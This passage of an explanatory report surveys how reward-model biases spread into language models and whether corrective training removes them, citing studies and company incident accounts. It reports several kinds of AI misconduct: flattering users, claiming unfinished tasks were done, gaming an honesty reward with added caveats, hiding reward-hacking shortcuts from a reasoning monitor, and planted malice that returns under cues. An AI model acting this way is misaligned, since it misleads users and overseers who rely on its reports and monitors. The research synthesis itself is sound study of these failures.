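Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did before the repair. If people are too fond of agreement, a reward model that favours it less than they do may still be an improvement. The study can't show whether this is so, because it used people's choices as the measure of success. It also did not train a policy against the repaired reward models.

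### Removing one bias can feed another

A repair that works on the reward model may still have side effects on the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the top-ranked Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change during training, so the penalty caused the change.

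The mechanism is probably that hedging adds length. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens subtracts 0.8 points for a ten-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the experiment detected no change in sycophancy.

In other settings, though, a length penalty might favour sycophantic answers. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people asking whether they had behaved badly, in cases where Reddit users thought they had. After adjusting for differences between models and prompts, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that in DPO and similar methods, a length correction did not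 relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Ordinary tests of reward models can miss a failed repair. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the reward model, the repair and the test data stay the same, but changing the reference policy changes the outcome, because training acts on the answers that the policy writes.

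Repairing a reward model can replace one bias with another. One published length correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four recent reward models ended up penalising length. For three of them, this penalty was stronger than their original preference for or against length. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different policies against the repaired reward, or using best-of-N, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

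### Changing the prompt and keeping the reward

Developers can also leave the flawed reward alone and change the instructions used in training. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, such as flattery, and remove it when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to flatter only when told to. In a related method, recontextualization, the policy writes answers under an instruction that discourages the trait, then trains on those answers paired with an instruction that allows it.

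An inoculating instruction could work because it leaves a round of training little room to increase flattery. If the instruction makes the policy flatter the user in 99% of its answers, a 1-point reward bonus for flattery at β = 1 raises the rate only to 99.6%. Training on those prompts can still spread other features, such as clarity. The single-round formula does not cover ordinary prompts without the instruction, where the effect depends on how the network generalises.

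*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) includes a small test in which the training signal favoured answers that were both playful and brief, with brevity treated as the unwanted trait. When the training prompts asked for brief answers, the model's later answers to neutral prompts were almost as playful as after ordinary training, but showed almost none of the brevity.

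This is the most direct counterexample to the strong form of the argument, that training on a signal which favours a trait must make the trait more common in use. The signal favoured brevity throughout. The argument depends on people using the model with the same kind of prompts it saw in training, and with inoculation those prompts differ.

The trait does not disappear, however. The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models behaved normally under ordinary prompts. But telling them "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and prompts that only mentioned writing code did so to some degree.

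The instruction also has to produce the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often failed to do so for harmful behaviour, perhaps because the model refused. It also cites earlier evidence that instructions protect less when they draw out less of the trait. An instruction can also be too strong. In one case in the playfulness experiments, the instruction drew out more of a trait than the training signal favoured, and training then reduced the trait. The insecure-code and playfulness results come from small, controlled settings, so it is uncertain how well the method would work over repeated rounds of training against a reward model that favours flattery.

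### When the detector is wrong

Every targeted repair needs a way to recognise the trait: a classifier, a direction in the activations, a rewriting model, or a person who can describe the trait in a prompt. Length is easy to recognise, but agreement is hard because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, an answer can endorse a user's belief through the points it includes, and soft endorsement is difficult to tell from neutrality. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them.

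Even a good detector can fail in this way. Suppose flattery again starts at 20% and earns 1 point, and the developers subtract 2 points whenever a detector finds it. The detector catches nine in ten flattering answers and never flags an answer without flattery. Flattery that it catches now loses 1 point overall, while the subtler flattery it misses still gains 1. The results below use β = 1 and start each round from the previous round's policy.

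| Round | Answers that flatter | Answers the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 33.9% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 0.2% |

The first round succeeds, but by the fourth, most answers flatter the user and the detector catches almost none of them. A larger penalty would not help, because it applies only to answers the detector catches. A second detector, kept out of training, would reveal the problem only if it could recognise the flattery that the first one misses. Two detectors trained on the same examples may well miss the same answers, much as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all overrated lists.

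## What happened when deployed models learned a reward's bias?

Researchers have tried most of these repairs on small models, often without training a policy on the repaired reward. Companies that run assistants for hundreds of millions of people have also had to repair biases, sometimes in a hurry. Almost all accounts of what happened come from the companies, because nobody outside has the reward signals, training data or discarded models. Their explanations are plausible, but most come from looking back at a training run that nobody repeated without the suspected cause.

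### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the result depends on how these signals are weighted. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, had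 attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The person who gives an answer a thumbs-up is the one who asked the question, so someone who wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat also judges the answer about muscle. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the bias towards agreement would be worst in this situation. OpenAI's account fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI gave no figure for how strongly the thumbs data favoured agreement.

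Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer, the thumbs signal adds 1.5 points, and the primary signal has 80% of the weight. A flattering answer then loses 0.5 points overall, and one round at β = 1 lowers the share of flattering answers from 20% to 13%. If a change moves a tenth of the total weight to the thumbs signal, a flattering answer still loses 0.25 points, so flattery would still fall in a test of that change. Three such changes make the weights equal. A flattering answer then gains 0.25 points, and one round raises the share from 20% to 24%, even though each signal scores flattery the same as before.

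OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those used to decide a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations tested mostly for harm that a malicious user might cause. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. But such tests also measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of judgment that the update had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please users in this way should do well on that measure.

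The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new version. Some thought this version's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Neither account discusses training the faulty version further. Speed is the obvious reason for restoring the old version instead, since a new training run would presumably have taken longer, and OpenAI was still working out the cause several days later.

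Further rounds of training without the thumbs signal would have reduced the flattery only if the remaining signals actively penalised it. Restoring the old version removed the update's effect whatever had caused it. But OpenAI also lost any improvements the update had made, and the restored model was still somewhat sycophantic. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The restored version kept an adjusted system prompt.

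### Training GPT-5 against a sycophancy score

OpenAI's first announced remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help if people tire of flattery, but it still measures what users like. For its next major model, OpenAI targeted sycophancy more directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and using that score as a reward signal in training.

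| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in gpt-5-main's answers than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users. So reinforcement learning, which had produced the flattery, also seems able to reduce it. The difference was that the reward now penalized answers that flattered the user.

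The size of the effect is harder to determine because GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in more than its reward signal. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it scored sycophancy or whether the tests used a different scorer from the training. If they used the same one, the results would miss any flattery that the scorer overlooks. The measurements on real conversations don't rule this out, but they do show that the improvement was not confined to a fixed set of prompts.

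The system card describes a similar fix for dishonesty. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks when it had not. The card suggests that models can learn to do this in reinforcement learning because tricking a fallible grader earns a high reward. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. When a question referred to a missing image, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rate fell from 61% to 11%, and on coding tasks it fell from 47% to 17%.

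These tests closely resemble the training tasks, which also included missing images and broken tools. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer. The model correctly declined 53% of them, up from 44%.

A reward for honesty can also go wrong. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in February 2026, while Anthropic was training a model called Mythos Preview, the model learned that warnings and qualifications raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty, and it began adding more and more of them. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier and changed the training environment before resuming training. Going back alone would have achieved little, because training the earlier copy with the same reward would have favoured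 the same caveats again.

By that spring, Anthropic had trouble checking its rewards at all. According to Xataka, it was producing training environments faster than its tools and staff could review them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

### How "goblin" spread

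The best-documented case of a reward's bias spreading through a series of models is the overuse of the word "goblin", because the word is easier to count than flattery. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026), the habit began with GPT-5.1, in November 2025 or perhaps a little earlier. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. These increases did not look alarming at the time.

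Mentions of the creatures rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their rewards with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither. This is the reward tilt, measured for a word. One reward stood out, the one that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (OpenAI gives the share of datasets with a positive tilt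 but not the size of the tilt.)

The reward was for playfulness, and a creature metaphor is an easy way to be playful, so the model was rewarded for mentioning goblins without anyone intending it. One "little goblin" in an answer might deserve a higher score. But the reward scored answers one at a time, and the fault was how often the word appeared across thousands of them. The counsellor model had a similar fault, having learned to start most of its replies with "Okay".

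OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Under the odds rule, this would happen only if ordinary prompts carried almost the same bonus, but they carried none. The rule assumes that each prompt can be treated separately, which was badly wrong here. A developer who checked the reward only on ordinary prompts would have found no reason to expect the habit to grow there.

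The habit also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a habit that reinforcement learning has made more common can appear in the examples that the next model learns to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not measure how much of the habit came from this data and how much came from the reward.

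Fine-tuning data can have a large influence. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that most of the safety-relevant properties examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected otherwise and warn against assuming the same of other models.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are excluded.

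So OpenAI fell back on the prompt. In Codex, its coding tool, it told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit is still in the model, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back. The account has no figures for a model trained after OpenAI changed the reward and the data, so it is unclear whether that better repair kept the habit out of later models.

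### A penalty on written reasoning

Unlike OpenAI's case, Google's involved a penalty meant to reduce bad behaviour, and no users encountered the result. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

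Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages have different bases, but they can be compared by treating the signs of hacking in the solutions as a count of shortcuts, which is only roughly right. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. A 26% increase would bring the total to 126, with about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by how often hacking words appeared would have seen a 61%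 improvement.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout training. That is decent evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, though it comes from one pair of runs. It is less clear that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, because reinforcement learning often increases reward hacking when a task allows it, and the passage Cheng quotes compares the two runs only on what the model wrote. The safer reading is that the penalty failed to stop the shortcuts and hid more of them.

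Google's penalty could apply only to shortcuts the model wrote about, so it missed those the model took without mentioning them. The imperfect flattery detector in the earlier example failed in the same way.

The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's stated policy is now to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning or using the monitors' outputs as a training signal. Google therefore gives up an easy source of corrective signal, but the reasoning stays useful for checking whether some other correction has worked.

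### Prompt, policy, reward or data

The repairs differ in how much a developer has to understand before making them, and in what they leave behind.

| What the developer changed | Where | What the developer needed first | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GPT-4o on the first night; GPT-5.5 in Codex | A description of the behaviour | The habit itself, if the instruction is missing |
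| Policy | GPT-4o rollback | An earlier version to return to | That version's own faults |
| Policy and training environment | Mythos Preview | A saved copy and a diagnosis | Ways to exploit the new environment |
| Reward | GPT-5 | A way to score sycophancy | Flattery that the score misses |
| Reward and data | Creature metaphors | The cause, and a way to find affected examples | The habit in models already in training |
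| Penalty on the reasoning (by accident) | Google's small run | Nothing | The shortcuts, with more of them silent |

The quick repairs came first because they needed no diagnosis. OpenAI could write an instruction against flattery within hours and restore an old model within a day. The system card for GPT-5, with its new reward signal, appeared more than three months later. OpenAI took about four months after first checking the creature words to withdraw the personality, even though anyone could count the words with a text search. OpenAI says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's outputs less than changes in post-training do.

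None of the cases shows a developer removing a bias by running more rounds against the reward that caused it. This is only weak confirmation of the theory, since no company had a reason to try. The companies also chose which failures to describe, and the goblin problem is not very embarrassing. They choose the comparisons too. thezvi complains that Google, in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, switches between two older models as the baseline so that the new one always comes out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. GPT-5's figures avoid this problem by using the latest GPT-4o as the baseline throughout.

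The goblins also point to a limit of rolling back that the GPT-4o case doesn't reveal. Restoring an earlier model undoes what training did to that model, but it doesn't remove answers the discarded version already wrote. If some of those answers are in a fine-tuning dataset, the next model will learn from them. OpenAI could at least search its data for "goblin", but it couldn't find an answer that tells a user they are basically right about muscle this way, because that answer contains no distinctive word.

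## Does later training remove a learned bias or only hide it?

After corrective training, a model may flatter people less often in its developer's tests. It may have lost the habit or only learned not to flatter people in conversations like those used for the correction. A trait is removed if it stays absent in situations unlike the corrective training, and hidden if it returns there. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins clearly only hides the habit of mentioning them, which comes back when someone deletes the instruction.

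Suppose developers use ordinary chat questions to train a model to correct people who think muscle turns into fat. A fair test would use a different task, such as editing a fitness leaflet that makes the same claim. If the model leaves the mistake in, the training only hid the bias. If the model fixes it, that is evidence that the training removed the bias, but not proof, because it might still appear in other situations.

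Almost nobody has run this test on a bias that came from a reward model. Christian and colleagues measured bias in reward models and found that some of it remained after training on a large set of comparisons. But they used much the same kind of one-word question each time, so they couldn't distinguish removal from hiding. Most other experiments track a bias that came from pretraining, or plant a trait by fine-tuning and then try to train it out, so they apply to reward models only by analogy.

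### Biases from pretraining

In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted a test from sociolinguistics to look for prejudice that language models don't express openly. The model reads a sentence in African American English or its equivalent in Standard American English, then completes a description of the speaker. A trait's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after the African American English version and its probability after the Standard American English version. This measures covert bias because the text never mentions race. To measure overt bias, they named a racial group instead of varying the dialect.

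*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hofmann and colleagues found the strongest covert bias in models trained with RLHF. Those finished models differed in many ways, so Barnhart and colleagues trained their own versions of Llama 3 8B on preference data, using DPO, a similar method called ORPO, and reinforcement learning against a reward model.

Llama 3 started out linking both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral traits to Standard American English. None of the methods changed this pattern much, and neither did longer training or other preference datasets. Overt bias was easier to change. (The 2024 workshop abstract of *Aligning to What?* was more pessimistic: in most cases, RLHF had worsened both kinds of bias or left them about the same.)

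Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the covert bias harder to change. Without it, DPO changed the average trait score by 0.175, which made a typical trait about 19% more likely after African American English relative to Standard American English. After 100,000 supervised examples, DPO changed the score by only 0.053, or about 5%. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it linked nearly all of them to Standard American English.

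These results are clearer evidence that the dialect bias persisted than that it was hidden. The preference data was about general helpfulness and harmlessness, so it probably did little to train the model to treat the two dialects alike. The theory predicts this outcome, because a reward that neither favors nor penalizes a feature leaves it as common as before. The larger change in overt bias looks more like hiding, since harmlessness training is more likely to cover text that names a racial group.

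Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to flattery in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. In one scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted. The prompt gives the true opinion of the person replying, in stars, and the model picks one of eight replies. From many such choices, Murthy and colleagues estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, to being kind and to how the person replying comes across.

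One study trained versions of Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets, using DPO and PPO. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The dataset had some effect, but Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did with every dataset and method. The models converged only under PPO and on only one of four measures, the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The PPO runs used the same reward model for both, so the remaining differences came from the models themselves. However, training lasted only one pass through the data.

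The formula for the best policy predicts that such differences last. Suppose one model flatters the user in 10% of its answers and another in 40%, and both train at β = 1 against a reward that scores flattering answers 1 point lower. After one round the rates are 3.9% and 19.7%, and after three they are 0.6% and 3.2%. The gap shrinks to less than 3 percentage points, but the second model's odds of flattering remain six times the first's throughout.

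A bias can also depend on the wording of the question. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, first directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios. The open model Olmo 3 7B answered "Monarch" every time when asked directly and in 93% of the scenarios, which they call a deep bias. Its most common random number, 42, fell from 73% of direct answers to 13% in the scenarios, so that bias is shallow.

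Vo and colleagues tested 4,442 such questions at each stage of the model's training. Deep biases affected 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end, while shallow biases, which depend on the wording, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Post-training added mostly shallow biases and did not reduce the overall rate of deep ones. These biases are harmless and did not come from a reward model, but the method would work well for studying flattery. A developer who tests only one wording could mistake a change in a shallow bias for a lasting correction.

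### Preferences that post-training adds

Later training also often preserves preferences from earlier post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a bias towards harmless options through the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias appeared when the model trained on preference comparisons with DPO. Later reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards left it unchanged in one version of the test and increased it in another. This is one of the closer parallels to a reward model's bias, because DPO uses the comparisons directly in place of a reward model. But a preference for harmless options isn't necessarily a fault, and the later training wasn't meant to remove it.

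*Distill to Detect* (2026) gives a simpler analogy. It describes a model with a planted preference for owls that was then trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The reward was for correct answers, so it should neither favour nor penalise this preference. Accuracy on the mathematics rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, while the preference for owls barely moved, from 0.94 to 0.92.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tried to remove a preference. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of the two majorities' answers. The copies ranged from never giving the Democratic majority's answer to giving it 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues then trained each copy again on new mixtures.

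A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers from both sides balanced the model's answers, whatever its starting point. With DPO, an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. This fits the odds rule, since balanced comparisons reward neither side.

Some models could not be balanced with any mixture when training included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same question. If a model gives the Republican answer 99% of the time, eight samples will all be the same 92% of the time, leaving GRPO no difference to learn from. Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies, which failed to recover in later rounds, may have had a similar problem, since their answers had also become less varied.

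Liu and colleagues also tried to flip the models' answers back. The table shows how often this worked for models trained in two stages. Some of these models had kept their first preference, and others had reversed it.

| First and final preference | Prompt demands the other side's answer | Last training update scaled down | Further fine-tuning towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
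| Democratic, Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican, Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic, Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

Prompts rarely brought the old preference back. Changing the weights flipped preferences much more often in models whose second stage of training had reversed the first than in models that had kept their preference. This is unsurprising when the change partly undoes the last stage. The fine-tuning result is more informative because it suggests that the models relearned an old preference more easily than they learned a new one. The contrast was sharper with three stages of training, where further fine-tuning flipped 62 to 83% of answers in the reversed models, compared with 25 to 28% in those that had kept their preference.

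So a preference can be hard to bring out with a prompt and still be easy to retrain. This experiment doesn't fully test removal, though, because it covered only reworded versions of training questions.

Replacing the model may not help either if the new one learns from the old one's answers. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on a partisan model's answers to tasks such as school mathematics, the smaller models picked up some of its political preference, and searching that data for political opinions would not have revealed the cause.

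### Faults that return with a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether later training removes a planted fault or only hides it. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. The researchers planted this fault by training GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

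After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no malicious answers to the standard test questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer in a template that looked like Python code, the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none. The correction therefore removed most of the fault and hid a small remainder. A test with 100 answers would miss a rate of 0.41% about two times in three.

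Mixing good data with the bad was much less effective. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat also looked normal on the standard questions, but it gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time with the coding template. Another model was trained on 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% normal recipes without fish. It gave malicious answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

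Dubiński and colleagues found similar triggers after inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour. Even harmless instructions, such as one to be a direct, honest assistant, could bring the malicious behaviour back. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, training on the model's own answers instead of another model's cut the rate of malicious behaviour under the original training prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, and removed the effect under two milder prompts. This is mildly encouraging for RLHF, which also trains a model on its own answers, but the result did not hold for every model they tried.

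These are analogies too, because a flattering answer differs from a malicious one and no reward model produced the fault. But they do show that a model can score almost perfectly on ordinary questions and still have a fault that returns in a recognisable setting.

### Why a correction might stay narrow

One likely reason is that the corrective data covers too few situations. The chat examples taught GPT-4o how to behave in chat, but the fault remained when prompts looked like code. OpenAI's honesty training for GPT-5 similarly produced large gains on tasks like those in training and a smaller gain on an outside benchmark.

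But coverage can't be the whole explanation, since the effects of training sometimes spread well beyond the training prompts. The reward that encouraged mentions of goblins applied to only one personality, but the habit also grew outside it. How far an effect spreads depends on which situations the network processes similarly, and developers often can't tell this in advance.

Another explanation, that tuning mainly changes the first few words of an answer, doesn't fit the experiments on dialect, butterflies and party politics. The biased answers in those experiments were only a word or a number, so if the explanation were right, those biases should have been the easiest to correct. With longer answers, a model could learn to open with a refusal and still be able to continue with harmful text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Qi and colleagues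 arguing that safety training should reach deeper than the first few words. The idea may still matter for flattery in long replies, where a model could correct the user in its first sentence and soften the correction later.

Ji and colleagues propose instead that the much larger pretraining data pulls the model back. They treat the model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts a dataset well can also store it in fewer bits. They prove that adding a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to both its pretraining data and its alignment data, at rates inversely related to the size of each dataset. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

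To test this, they fine-tuned small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started out better, but they got worse faster in the second stage and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

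This supports the idea of a pull towards earlier behaviour, but only when someone trains the model further. The experiments don't show a corrected model drifting back on its own. The opposing examples also taught bad behaviour directly, so pretraining can't be the only cause. And the proof treats all the data as one pool, ignoring the order of training, whereas Dubiński and colleagues found that good data worked far better after the bad data than mixed with it.

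### Corrections that reached further

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reversed a broad fault with very little data. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers on a set of 44 varied questions. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut malicious answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous reply. The questions were not about writing secure code, so the correction generalized beyond the training examples.

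A similar amount of correct health advice also worked, leaving 0.5%. But the model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverses the training more fully, while data from another domain may mostly suppress its wider effects. In a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level by the end of the correction.

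This makes the result easier to reconcile with the one from the coding template. Dubiński and colleagues corrected an insecure-code model with chat data, which comes from another domain. It would be useful to know whether training on secure code also removes the malicious answers that appear with the template.

Wang and colleagues also found a possible way to detect hidden faults inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and found a feature associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text. Strengthening it made GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it in the faulty models suppressed the behaviour. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature became more active even though behavioural tests found nothing. A developer could run the same check after a correction, but someone would first have to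 find the feature for flattery.

In 2026, Vo and colleagues also reduced bias on unfamiliar questions, but did not remove it completely. They fine-tuned Olmo on 60 of their arbitrary-choice questions, with many valid answers to each. Across the 4,442 test questions, the share with a deep bias fell from 10.8% to 6.3%. Before this training, the model always named The Lion King when asked for a random Disney film, and did so in 80% of the everyday scenarios. Afterwards it named several films, although the training had not included that question.

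The researchers conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, because the share of questions with a shallow bias fell by more percentage points, from 25.0% to 14.7%. But the deep and shallow shares each fell by about two fifths of their starting values. The conclusion is better supported for correction through the system prompt alone, which cut deep biases by 15% and shallow ones by 23%.

### When a correction is likely to last

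The corrections that worked best targeted the trait directly and gave the model examples of what to do instead. This may be why supervised fine-tuning seemed to entrench a bias when Barnhart and colleagues used general instructions, but easily removed a preference when Liu and colleagues trained on the political questions themselves. Barnhart and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and they note that training the whole model might have changed the biases more. But Vo and colleagues also adjusted only a small set of added weights, and they cut deep biases by about two fifths with examples chosen to counter them.

 

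Earlier training can also help or hinder a correction. GPT-4o had learned to behave well from a vast amount of data before training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it malicious. If models do tend to return to earlier behaviour, that tendency would have helped Wang and colleagues' correction, but it would hinder an attempt to remove a bias learned in pretraining.

This suggests that some forms of sycophancy will be easier to remove than others. Yao and colleagues found that post-training largely preserves the base models' tendency to weigh a claim by who makes it. It also makes models much firmer in their answers, so they may change them less often even if they are no less sensitive to who is speaking. A developer who counted only changed answers could wrongly conclude that training had removed the bias.

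By contrast, post-training adds the habit of giving up an answer because the user objects. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also points to post-training as the main influence on where models give in. Among released models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a model's own DPO version best predicted which questions it gave in on. Another model trained from the same base by a different route was a much weaker predictor, and the base model was the weakest. The base was a much better predictor for one group of models, which were trained by reinforcement learning directly from it.

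If post-training creates the habit of giving in to pressure, better post-training has a good chance of removing it. The corrective examples would need to cover many kinds of tasks and show the model keeping right answers under pressure and changing wrong ones. The tests would need to include tasks that the examples left out.

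## Can constitutional training undo a bias introduced earlier?

Constitutional training can supply many corrective examples without people having to write or judge each one, because a language model can do both from a short list of principles. It should be able to reduce a bias if the principles address it and the model applying them detects it. But some of the training signal may still come from the people who introduced the bias, as it did in the original version of the method.

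### Critique, revise, compare

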